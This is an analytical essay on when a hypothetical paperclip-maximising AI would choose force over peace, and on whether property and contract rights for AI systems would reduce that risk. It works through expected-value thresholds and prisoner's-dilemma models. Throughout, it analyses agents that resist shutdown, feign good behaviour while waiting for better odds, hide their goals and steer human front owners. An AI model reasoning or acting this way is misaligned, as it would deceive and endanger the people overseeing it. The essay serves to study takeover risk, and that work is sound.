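The following calculation is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a result from the literature. Let $T$ be the value of the agent's best peaceful course, $W$ the value of a harmful course that succeeds, and $F$ the value of one that fails, all counted in paperclips. Suppose that $F$ is less than $T$ and $T$ is less than $W$. If the harmful course succeeds with probability $p$, it has a higher expected value than peace when

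$$pW + (1-p)F > T, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{T-F}{W-F}.$$

The fraction on the right is the threshold probability, which doesn't depend on the number of people harmed. With $T = 100$, $W = 1000$ and $F = 0$, it is 0.1, so the agent chooses harm even if it expects to fail almost nine times in ten. If peace yields 900 paperclips instead of 100, the threshold rises to 0.9.

Suppose an agent's only reason to harm people is to avoid being switched off. It would make 1,000 paperclips if left alone, but there is a probability $r$ that people will switch it off before it makes any, so peace is worth $(1-r) \times 1000$ paperclips. If removing the people would let it make the same 1,000 and a failed attempt would leave it with none, the attempt scores higher than peace when its chance of success is above $1-r$. With a 10% risk of shutdown, the agent needs a better than 90% chance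 of success, but with a 90% risk it needs only a better than 10% chance. Such an agent is therefore most dangerous when people are almost certain to switch it off but can't do so yet.

The threshold also depends on exactly what the agent wants. In the table, a successful harmful course always produces 1,000 paperclips and a failed one produces none.

| Agent's goal | Threshold if peace yields 100 | Threshold if peace yields 900 |
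|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible, whenever they come | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| At most 120 paperclips | 0.83 | No odds are good enough |
| Paperclips soon (each year's delay cuts their value by 10%; peace pays now, force in ten years) | 0.29 | No odds are good enough |
| Paperclips with diminishing returns (value is the square root of the number) | 0.32 | 0.95 |

An agent that is quickly satisfied has little to gain from force. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and would lose time by gathering resources. But such an agent may also lose little if force fails. An agent that wants a million paperclips might be 99.9% sure it has made them, and could become 99.99% sure if it had the whole planet's resources for recounting. If people would melt the paperclips down after a failed attempt to take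 those resources, force scores higher than peace only if its chance of success exceeds a threshold just above 0.999. If they would switch the agent off but leave the paperclips alone, the threshold is zero, because the agent loses nothing by failing.

An impatient agent favours whichever course yields paperclips sooner. In the table that is peace, but if force were quick and the 900 paperclips from trade took ten years to arrive, the same impatience would lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.31. Aversion to risk raises the threshold when peace is safe, but it may not when people might switch the agent off, because peace is then risky too. In any case, a strict paperclip maximiser is not averse to risk.

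Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes much the same comparison and finds it somewhat reassuring. He argues that an AI that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of doing so, is less of a threat than the usual analysis of very powerful AIs suggests. It is less likely to win, and it also has less reason to try, because it must compare cooperation with an attempt that might fail. He too thinks that goals that take few resources to satisfy lower the risk.

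That result is less reassuring if the agent can wait. Suppose success yields 1,000 paperclips and the agent has a 30% chance of success now, for an expected 300 paperclips. If it behaves well for a year, it has a 90% chance of still being in operation and, if it is, an 80% chance of success. Waiting therefore yields an expected $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 1000 = 720$ paperclips, so the agent waits. During that year, its conduct looks the same as that of an agent that will always prefer peace.

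The same numbers show when a threat would work. Suppose peace is worth 100 paperclips without concessions and 400 with them. An agent with a 20% chance of success can expect 200 from force, so it would prefer the concessions but would carry out the threat if people refused. An agent with a 5% chance can expect only 50, so it would back down, and people who understood this could ignore the threat. A maximiser's threat is therefore credible only if force already beats peace without concessions, unless the maximiser can commit in advance to using force even when peace would yield more paperclips. An agent able to rewrite its own program might be able to do that.

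### Trade and plentiful resources

Hall and Waser both raise the economic objection that trade would be worth more to the agent than anything it could get by force. Hall appeals in particular to comparative advantage.

The objection is stronger than one might expect, because comparative advantage applies even if the agent is better than people at everything. Suppose that in an hour the agent can make 100 paperclips or check 100 reels of wire, while a person can make one paperclip or check ten reels. To check ten reels, the agent has to give up making ten paperclips, while the person gives up only one. If the person checks ten reels for the agent in exchange for five paperclips, both gain. War would put these gains at risk, destroy factories and power stations, and kill people who know how to run them.

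But comparative advantage only shows that trading is better than having no dealings at all, not that it is better than taking the other party's things. The agent in the example gains five paperclips an hour by hiring the person. If it could make fifty an hour with the land and energy that keep the person alive, it would make more paperclips by taking them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar argument in reply to Waser. They accept that trade may be the easiest way to get resources from people, but only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

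The trade objection therefore works well against an AI system of moderate ability that needs human suppliers and customers. Such a system has a high $T$ and a low chance of success. The objection is weak against a system that no longer needs people, the sort Bostrom had in mind.

Tipler objects that there are plenty of resources beyond Earth. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and an agent that can build in space might find it easier to collect energy and cool its computers there. Such an agent seems to have little reason to fight eight billion people over the Earth's small share.

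Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent with access to the asteroids could use the Earth as well. They find it implausible that stripping the Earth would take more resources than it yielded, given how easily humans have extracted a surplus. Their reply is correct as far as it goes, but it leaves out what the agent could lose in a fight. If the Earth would add only a billionth to what the agent could have anyway, peace is worth almost as much as victory. If failure would also leave the agent with nothing, it would need to be almost certain of winning for a fight to be the better choice.

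However, an agent already well established in space might not lose everything if it were defeated. If victory is worth 1,000, peace 999 and defeat 998, conflict scores higher than peace once the chance of victory exceeds only 0.5. Abundance also would not remove the agent's other motive, since people could still switch it off or build a competitor. And the agent would presumably begin on Earth and need matter and energy from there to go anywhere else.

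### Would removing people close off options?

Gallow doubts that instrumental reasoning pushes an agent towards eliminating humanity. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown to us. He finds it plausible that some resources would be useful to her, but denies that this makes her likely to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take and he might fail. People often reply that getting resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes we know something about Sia's desires.

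He assigns Sia's desires at random to see what can be predicted about her. Each complete way the world could turn out satisfies her to some degree. We expect the same degree for every world, and learning how much she likes one doesn't help us predict how much she likes another. She is therefore equally likely to prefer either of any two options, whether they involve acquiring resources or dancing the Macarena. She can be more likely to choose some options than others only when there are more than two or when one choice leads to further choices.

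Gallow finds three such biases. In many decisions, Sia is more likely than not to keep her present desires. She also leans towards options that leave less to chance, at least if her desires are normally distributed. He measures how little an option leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each possible outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. A certain outcome scores 1 and a fair coin toss between two outcomes scores about 0.71. The certain outcome is more likely than the coin toss to be her favourite option, and also more likely to be her least favourite, because its value isn't an average of good and bad results.

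The remaining bias is towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees five prizes one at a time and can take the current one or wait for the next. If every prize is equally likely to be her favourite, the first has only a one in five chance of being it, so she will probably wait.

Gallow argues that this does not give Sia a reason to get rid of people who could switch her off and end her choices. Other agents tend to force decisions on us, so a world without humans might contain fewer choices. The bias also favours the possibility of further choices rather than a guarantee of them. If Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette that leads to the same choice again if she survives, she will tend to play. Trying to eliminate humanity might also leave a great deal to chance, since the outcome would depend on how people responded.

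Even if these biases did favour extinction, they might not favour it by much. A person choosing a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to choose either.

This is a good argument against calling catastrophe the default outcome for an AI system we know nothing about, but it has little effect on the premise about mass harm when the agent is a paperclip maximiser. Losing a choice matters to that agent only if the choice would have led to more paperclips, in which case the loss makes $W$ smaller.

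Sia's desires are also peculiar because how much she likes one complete world is independent of how much she likes any other. She may love a thousand paperclips made after a quiet morning and hate a thousand made after a busy one. Instrumental reasoning needs an agent that wants the same kind of thing in many different circumstances, and most of what we call goals are like that. Gallow reasonably says we shouldn't rule out that an agent calculating the digits of pi would rather not take time off to repurpose humanity's atoms, but we can allow for that preference without making every such preference random.

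### An AI that can't trust its successors

The economist Joshua Gans gives a more surprising reason for thinking that a paperclip maximiser might leave people alone. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a model in which it does not. He uses a "jungle" economy, where there is no law and stronger agents take whatever weaker agents have. People's strength $s$ runs from 0 to 1. The AI starts with no strength and can spend resources to gain some. If people of strength $s$ hold resources $f(s)$, and reaching strength $y$ costs $c(y)$, the AI is left with

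$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y).$$

The AI takes everything if, at every level of strength, the next people's resources are worth more than the extra strength needed to rob them. In our own example, people hold 100 units in total, evenly spread, and building the strength to rob the weakest fraction $y$ of them uses $40y^2$ units. The AI then robs everyone ($y = 1$) and is left with 60 units. If building that strength uses $100y^2$ units instead, the AI stops at $y = 0.5$ and is left with 25, because robbing the stronger half would use more than they own.

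Gans then asks how the AI would become stronger. He assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. But the paperclip maker would have the same problem with this new AI that humans have with the paperclip maker. The new AI would seek resources for a different goal, and it would soon be strong enough to keep them for itself, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip maker foresees this and never switches it on. It will use AIs that do research, since they don't accumulate power and have the same reason not to create an AI that does. All these AIs remain too weak to take anything by force, so they have to trade.

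Gans considers whether the paperclip maker could give its successor the goal of collecting resources and handing them over. He thinks the successor might still refuse to stop, because there would always be some chance that it would be needed again or need more power. He admits that he can't answer the more basic objection that an AI might improve itself and keep its goal without creating a separate agent. If it can, the takeover in his earlier model becomes possible again. He says his paper is "not so much a call for complacency" as a set of conditions that would give some assurance if they held.

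Those conditions are demanding. An agent that runs more copies of itself has gained power, and if the copies work towards the same paperclips, it has no conflict of interest to fear. Gans also assumes that the successor would certainly take everything. If the agent thinks the successor might be loyal, switching it on is another gamble. If the agent expects 100 paperclips without a successor, 1,000 with a loyal one and none with a disloyal one, it should switch the successor on if it is more than 10% confident of loyalty. People build AI systems without proof that they can control them, and an AI could decide to do the same. Still, the argument gives a cautious maximiser a reason to hesitate before gaining power, which the usual paperclip story leaves out.

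### From useful to catastrophic

A maximiser with a known goal and known odds will choose mass harm if the sum favours it. To reach a conclusion about AI systems that people might really build, one needs more than this, and Thorstad sets out what is missing by separating three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as resources, would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
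- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful, and even if it does, that doesn't show how far it will go. Most people want a salary, few would harm others badly to get rich, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world, partly because they would fail, but also because most of them wouldn't like it even if they succeeded. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit therefore needs a separate argument that the agents in question care so little about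 everything else that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power.

The theorems about power don't provide that argument. Turner and colleagues show that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that this mainly shows that an AI already bent on disempowering people would resist being switched off, not that an AI would want to disempower people in the first place. He accepts that the result would matter more if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. Whether they would see it that way depends on how likely people were to switch them off and whether they had an easier way to stay on.

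Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, has given the most influential argument that some AI systems would go that far. In Thorstad's summary, it has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
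4. Some of these misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith uses "high-impact" to mean roughly more than $1 trillion of damage in total, according to the table of his premises in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023). He expects misaligned agents to seek power because, in a passage Tarsney quotes, he takes power to be useful for accomplishing objectives almost by definition. Carlsmith (2022) adds in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI capabilities. One can challenge almost any of the premises, but the dispute over Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is mostly about how badly misaligned the agents would be.

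Defenders usually give three reasons to expect serious misalignment. First, designers may reward the wrong thing. One agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low, learned to put a bucket over its head. Second, a system may learn the wrong goal. An agent trained to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. Third, bad goals may be hard to detect, particularly if the system has a reason to hide them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds that punishing a system whenever it visibly seeks power could teach it to do so discreetly.

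Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but thinks these examples show far less of it than a catastrophe would require. An AI that slightly overvalued people's drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed the loss. He argues that the examples come largely from simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean much better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

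That answer is good evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it were pursuing a goal over many steps and could gain by ignoring what it understood. The refusal therefore doesn't refute Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, though Thorstad is right that the example of the bucket-wearing gardener doesn't establish it.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who take such risks seriously, concede that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. They compare AI systems to nation states, which compete for power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they value the welfare of foreigners at least modestly. Valuing people modestly may not be enough to restrain a maximiser. In the Bit Universe, the agent valued the human region at 1.6 points but burned it because burning it was worth 2 points.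 Whether modest concern would protect people depends on how much the agent could gain by overriding it, and a very capable agent could gain a great deal.

Carlsmith's argument also requires a weaker claim than Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is about a wide range of agents. Carlsmith's premise is that some misaligned systems will seek power in harmful ways. If ninety-nine systems in a hundred would never consider doing so, the outcome would still depend on whether those systems, and the people working with them, could stop the remaining one.

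## What owning property would change

A maximiser compares what it could get by force with the best it could get peacefully, so its choice depends partly on its peaceful options. For an agent that wants steel and energy, those are mostly buying, selling and keeping what it has bought. Ownership is one way to gain and keep resources, so a right to own things would make peace more valuable to the agent. Over time, it could also make the agent better at fighting.

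### What a legal right adds to control

Suppose a paperclip maximiser runs a wire mill. It controls the mill if the machines follow its instructions, whether because it holds the passwords, because it keeps everyone else out or because nobody has noticed. If it also owned the mill, the police and courts would defend that control at public expense by responding to break-ins and settling rival claims. With control alone, it would have to guard the mill itself, using steel for fences that it could have made into paperclips.

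Ownership also changes what strangers will do for the agent. A bank will lend against a mill if it can take the mill when the borrower defaults, which requires the borrower to have the legal right to pledge it. A supplier will send wire on credit if it can sue for the price, and an engineer will work for a month before payday if a court would enforce her wages. Because they can rely on the courts, they don't need to trust the agent.

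Finally, an owner can keep its gains openly. A thief has to hide what it has taken, so it can't advertise for staff or put up a larger building next door. Owning property openly would be especially useful to an agent that expects to make paperclips for a very long time, because it could plan decades ahead without expecting someone to discover a theft and undo it.

The benefits of owning property depend on what police, banks and suppliers will do. In a place with no working courts, a legal right adds almost nothing to the control an agent already has, and it adds little for an agent that is stronger than the police. So a maximiser wants ownership only for how it makes other people behave, and only while that behaviour leads to more paperclips.

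### When buying beats seizing

The agent chooses between buying property and seizing it by comparing the expected gain in paperclips. Suppose a factory would let the agent make 1,000 extra paperclips. The owner will sell it for a sum that would otherwise have paid for 300, so buying leaves the agent 700 ahead. An attempt to seize the factory has an 80% chance of success. Either way, the attempt uses up resources worth 50 paperclips, and the agent loses another 200 because its suppliers stop dealing with it. The expected gain from seizing is 0.8 × 1,000 − 50 − 200 = 550 paperclips, so the agent buys.

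If the agent could keep the theft secret, it would not lose its suppliers. Seizing the factory would then be worth 750, and the agent would steal it. It would also steal the factory if the owner raised the price from 300 to 500, because buying would then be worth less than even a theft that everyone found out about. When such an agent deals honestly, we can therefore infer something about prices and detection, but very little about its attitude to other people's property.

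Buying also tends to get harder as the agent acquires more. The people who value their property least sell first. Eventually the agent reaches people who need their remaining land to grow food, or their share of the electricity to heat their homes, and who won't sell at a price it would want to pay. An agent that needs a thousand tonnes of steel may never get that far, but a maximiser with an open-ended goal can buy a great deal and still reach a point where taking the rest would use fewer resources than buying it.

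### Holding things in someone else's name

An agent can get much of the benefit of ownership without owning anything. A person or company can own the mill while the agent makes the decisions. The courts protect that owner like any other, and the bank lends to them. *Human Indignity* (2018), an early paper on AI and legal rights, calls using a company this way a loophole, and warns that once an AI had legal standing through a company, legislators might grant AI systems equal rights as a matter of equal treatment.

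For the agent, the weakness of the arrangement is that the human can end it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, discusses companies, called A-corps, through which AI systems would act. It concedes that if the AI's private goal diverges from that of the human who owns the company, the human won't naturally want the company's assets to serve the AI's goal. She could sell the mill, and the courts would side with her.

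The agent would therefore have to keep her ignorant, pay her well, or make itself so useful that she couldn't run the mill without it. The last seems the most realistic, because it needs no deception. An owner who can't tell whether a proposed purchase of wire is sensible, and who has always profited by agreeing, has lost most of her control even though she still has her legal right.

### The law in late 2026

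AI systems currently own nothing. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein write that under current law an AI system, however capable, has no legal rights or duties and belongs to whoever created it. Someone who promises to pay an AI for its work can break the promise without penalty. If they do pay, the AI's owner can take the money. The owner can also forbid the deal or delete the system.

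At least four American states explicitly prohibit AI personhood, according to *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026). Legal personhood, which companies have as well as human beings, means being able to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Legislators elsewhere have proposed bills, including one in Missouri that would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors. Pairing these bans makes sense because a system that couldn't own a mill could otherwise direct a company that did. Even together, the bans wouldn't stop a human director from signing whatever the system recommends.

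Delaware may go the other way. Hoel and Aguirre report that the state is exploring something like a single-member limited liability company run entirely by an AI agent, which they think would in practice give the agent the rights of a corporation. In an essay about the paper, *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) refers more loosely to "shortsighted proposals in places like Delaware" and suggests that such companies could arrive in 2027. The plan is still under discussion and is not yet law. Its importance would depend largely on who was entitled to the profits. If a human were the single member, the AI would control the company only as long as that person allowed it, as in an A-corp. If the AI could keep and spend the profits as it chose, it would in effect be an owner.

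### Humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein think the present law makes violent conflict more likely. They consider AI systems of moderate power, which have some chance of escaping or defeating human control but would run real risks in trying. They assume that such a system's goals differ at least partly from its owner's.

A company that owns a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% has a reason to replace it, because a system with 80% overlap would be worth much more. The system can foresee this and has a reason to resist. Governments would help the company, so the system has to expect opposition from people in general, even though only the company profits from replacing it.

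The model has two players, humans and AIs. Each can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The table gives the AI's payoff first and the humans' payoff second.

| No rights | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
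| **AI ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by ignoring one another. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player could gain by changing its own choice alone.

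The exact payoffs are arbitrary, but their order reflects four assumptions: a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of the resources at stake, attacking is better than being attacked, and a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein admit that other orders are possible, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest such problem to escape. That choice makes sense for testing a remedy but less sense for estimating how likely war is, because war is certain in this game unless something changes.

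### Why a right not to be shut down does too little

If the AI fights because it expects people to switch it off, the obvious remedy is to give it a basic right not to be turned off, deleted or given new goals. Even with this right, its owner could make it work for human purposes almost all the time. When Salib and Goldstein consider this case, they therefore rename the humans' hostile option "exploit" and the AI's peaceful option "obey".

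| Right not to be shut down | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

The right to own property moves 1,500 in payoff from humans to the AI when humans exploit the AI and it obeys. The AI now does better by obeying (1,500) than by rebelling (1,000). Humans still do better by exploiting the AI (3,500) than by ignoring it (3,000). The only equilibrium is for humans to exploit and the AI to obey, which is better for both than war.

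But the arrangement is safe only as long as people keep treating the AI badly. If they became kinder and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

This result is also sensitive to the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein change one number, so that a player who attacks a peaceful opponent gets 3,999 instead of 5,000. Without rights, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer to the AI can now satisfy both sides. The AI needs more than 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile, which leaves humans with less than 2,999, and humans need more than 3,000 to go on exploiting it. Both conditions can hold only when a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000.

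Below that figure, a large enough transfer leaves no stable pair of fixed choices, because the best responses form a circle. Humans would rather ignore an obedient AI than exploit it, but the AI would attack humans who ignored it. Humans would respond to the attack with hostility, and the AI would then be better off obeying.

The AI would also have little reason to believe the promise. Everything the right gives the AI comes from humans, so humans gain by withdrawing the right as soon as they safely can. If they expect AI systems to grow stronger, they have a further reason to strike early. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Peloponnesian War, which Thucydides blamed on Sparta's alarm at the growing power of Athens. An AI that expects humans to break the promise has the same incentives as it would without property rights.

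### How contracts change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. They begin with an ordinary sale. A seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, who could pay 3 for them. If both keep the bargain, each ends up with 3. If neither can rely on a court to enforce the bargain, each does better by cheating. The table gives the buyer's payoff first and the seller's second.

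| What the buyer and seller do | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Buyer keeps the money, seller delivers | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller keeps the goods | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a contract, the sale is another prisoner's dilemma, so it never happens. A contract lets the victim sue, which lowers the payoff from cheating from 5 to 2, so both sides keep the deal. Contracts could also allow an AI to design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to spend on its own goal.

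Courts can enforce a bargain only if they would survive its breach, so Salib and Goldstein rely on a very large number of small bargains between humans and AIs. A single contract not to attack each other would be unenforceable, because if either side broke it and won, there would be no court left to hear the case and perhaps nobody left to bring it.

One small bargain yields each side 3, far less than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. But the players can keep trading until one of them attacks, which ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001. With enough trade ahead, the payoffs are as follows, again with the AI's first.

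| Rights to contract, property and claims for damage | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

If humans trade, the AI now does better by trading too. Salib and Goldstein argue that this makes humans' promise to respect the AI's rights believable, because humans who took those rights away would lose their own gains from trade. A right to make contracts gives humans something, unlike a right not to be shut down, which takes something from them.

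These rights depend on one another. If an AI could make contracts but not own property, its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. If it could own property but not sue people who deliberately damaged it, they could demand its earnings and threaten to damage it if it refused. Salib and Goldstein's example is the Portuguese Inquisition, which concentrated on the wealthiest Jewish merchants because it could extort their money by threatening prosecution. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal because they couldn't recover debts from people the Inquisition had imprisoned. Salib and Goldstein's scheme therefore also protects AIs from destruction, as a way to support trade.

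There is also evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of war find that countries which depend on each other economically fight less. This is decent evidence about people and governments, but they usually care about something besides profit, whereas a maximiser would respond only to the profit.

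### Where the peace could break down

The last table has two equilibria, because mutual attack is still one of them. If humans attack, an AI that was trying to trade gets nothing, so each side has to be fairly sure of the other. How sure depends on how much trade is worth. Let $V$ be the total value of trade to the AI and $q$ the probability that humans will trade and not attack. Trading has the higher expected value when

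$$qV > 5000q + 1000(1-q), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{1000}{V-4000}.$$

After 1,667 exchanges, when trade is only just worth more than attack, the AI would need to be 99.9% sure that humans mean to trade. With 2,000 exchanges, worth 6,000, it would need to be more than 50% sure, and with trade worth 10,000, about 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein see a role for law here even if it can't change the payoffs. By granting rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, people could show that they mean to trade. The signal would be convincing because they would be giving up the chance to keep exploiting weak systems for free.

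Salib and Goldstein's treatment of time is less convincing. They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But an agent that values each exchange 1% less than the one before would value even an endless series of them at only 300 in total. For the total to reach 5,000, the fall per exchange has to be below 0.06%. This might happen if exchanges are very frequent, and Salib and Goldstein do imagine billions of them. Still, even a perfectly patient maximiser would have to discount for the chance that people will end the trade.

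The model also lets the value of trade grow for ever while fixing the value of victory at 5,000, which seems to overstate the case for peace. An AI that had defeated humanity would use what it won to build more factories, and its output could grow for ever too. The fair comparison is between growth with human trading partners, who use up some of the world's resources, and growth without them, after a war that destroyed some of those resources. The answer again depends on whether people have anything to offer.

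Salib and Goldstein accept that, in the long run, the peace depends on the AI wanting human labour. Trade in existing resources could sustain it for a while, but only until those resources belong to whoever values them most. Comparative advantage can give the AI a reason to hire people even if it is better at everything, but only if paying them doesn't use up whatever it is shortest of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it will gladly hire people to look after its servers and pay them in energy or vaccine formulas, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it has a reason to take the power supply for itself and let humans "starve in the dark".

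A paperclip maximiser looks more like the second case. It wants metal, land and energy, which people also use. Salib and Goldstein answer the general worry by suggesting that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and end its energy shortage. That would help in the case of an AI seeking prime numbers if chips then became the bottleneck. But an agent that can always turn more energy and matter into paperclips may never have any to spare.

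### When the agent gets richer

The threshold probability also shows what rights would do. In the earlier case, success by force was worth $W = 1000$ paperclips, failure $F = 0$ and peace $T = 100$. Peace is worth so little here because the agent's owner takes nearly everything the agent produces. The threshold is 0.1, so an agent with a 0.3 chance of success chooses force.

If the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage raise $T$ to 500, the threshold rises to 0.5. The same agent then prefers peace, though its goal and strength haven't changed.

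But the agent can now save, and if its wealth later raises its chance of success to 0.6, attacking is worth an average of 600 paperclips while peace is still worth 500, so it attacks. A far-sighted agent would plan for this from the start and trade honestly in the meantime, like the agent that waits for better odds.

People could raise $T$ above 600 by offering the agent better terms, strengthen their defences to bring its chance of winning back below 0.5, or reduce $W$, the amount it would win. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people. If such a system cut $W$ from 1,000 to 800, the threshold would rise to 500/800, or about 0.63, and an agent with a 0.6 chance would stay at peace. Each of these measures works only while it keeps up with the agent's growth.

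Salib and Goldstein recognise that rights would increase the risk if an AI of moderate power used them to become so strong that it would lose nothing meaningful in a conflict and gain nothing from trade. To prevent this, they propose attaching duties to the rights and denying AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private. But the agent in the example attacks when it is still much weaker than that. It has a four in ten chance of losing everything and could gain 500 paperclips from trade, but it attacks because its expected gain from doing so is 600. So the risk begins well before an AI becomes as strong as they describe, unless trade is worth more than total victory, as their last table assumes. In that case, the AI would do better to trade even if it were certain to win.

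They also argue that where rights make any difference, they are more likely to prevent a war than to cause one, because war is practically certain without them. That certainty follows from the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't hold for every agent. An agent with a 0.05 chance of success would keep the peace without any rights, since it would expect 50 paperclips from force and 100 from peace. If rights made it rich and raised its chance to 0.6, they would cause the conflict.

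Salib and Goldstein answer that such an AI was never weak. If money was all it lacked, it could have got some by persuading people to help it, making promises or copying itself across the internet. This shows that withholding rights doesn't guarantee safety, but it leaves open whether a bank account would add to the AI's power.

### Peace on worse and worse terms

Extending another of Salib and Goldstein's examples suggests that war isn't the only thing people have to fear from a rich agent. In the example, humans and AIs compete for resources worth 100 units. A war would destroy 20, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each can expect 40. Both sides would do better with any division that gives each more than 40, which leaves 20 units to bargain over.

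Suppose the AI's chance of winning grows to 90%. It can then expect 72 units from war, and humans only 8. That leaves 20 units to bargain over, so peace is still possible, but any deal the AI will accept leaves humans with less than 28. Peace may last throughout this shift in power. If it does, humanity still loses most of its share of the world, through a series of agreements that were each better for it than war at the time.

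Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Drawing on law and philosophy, they argue that almost any rights for AI systems would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. Hoel explains in his essay that the purpose of rights is freedom from control. Companies have gained many of the rights of a person over several hundred years, and an AI running a company would inherit them all at once. It could, for example, spend money to influence elections. People also see AI systems as persons much more readily than they do companies, and AI systems can argue for their own rights. Hoel and Aguirre expect that some would use whatever rights they had to get more.

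Hoel's most vivid example is voting. An AI can make copies of itself, so if AI systems had the vote, they would soon outnumber human voters. This example alone doesn't answer Salib and Goldstein, who don't propose votes for AI systems and expressly reject a right to reproduce. But the slippery-slope argument concerns whether people could keep these limits once wealthy AI systems were lobbying against them. Salib and Goldstein offer companies as proof that non-human entities can safely hold property, but the history of companies also helps Hoel and Aguirre, because it shows how one set of rights can lead to another.

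In much of *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre argue that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, it wouldn't be the sort of consciousness that grounds personhood. This doesn't affect Salib and Goldstein's safety argument for AI rights, which depends on how the systems would behave. A paperclip maximiser would respond to the same incentives whether or not it felt anything.

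Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, dispute the link between rights and loss of control. They answer critics, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, who worry that rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. They argue that American law already balances one right against another, so even if an AI were a legal person with a right to go on existing, the law could require a switch that suspended it and stored its state so it could be restarted. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. This is a good answer to the claim that rights would make an off-switch illegal. But for a paperclip maximiser, permanent suspension would be as bad as deletion, so it would resist being suspended unless it expected people to restart it.

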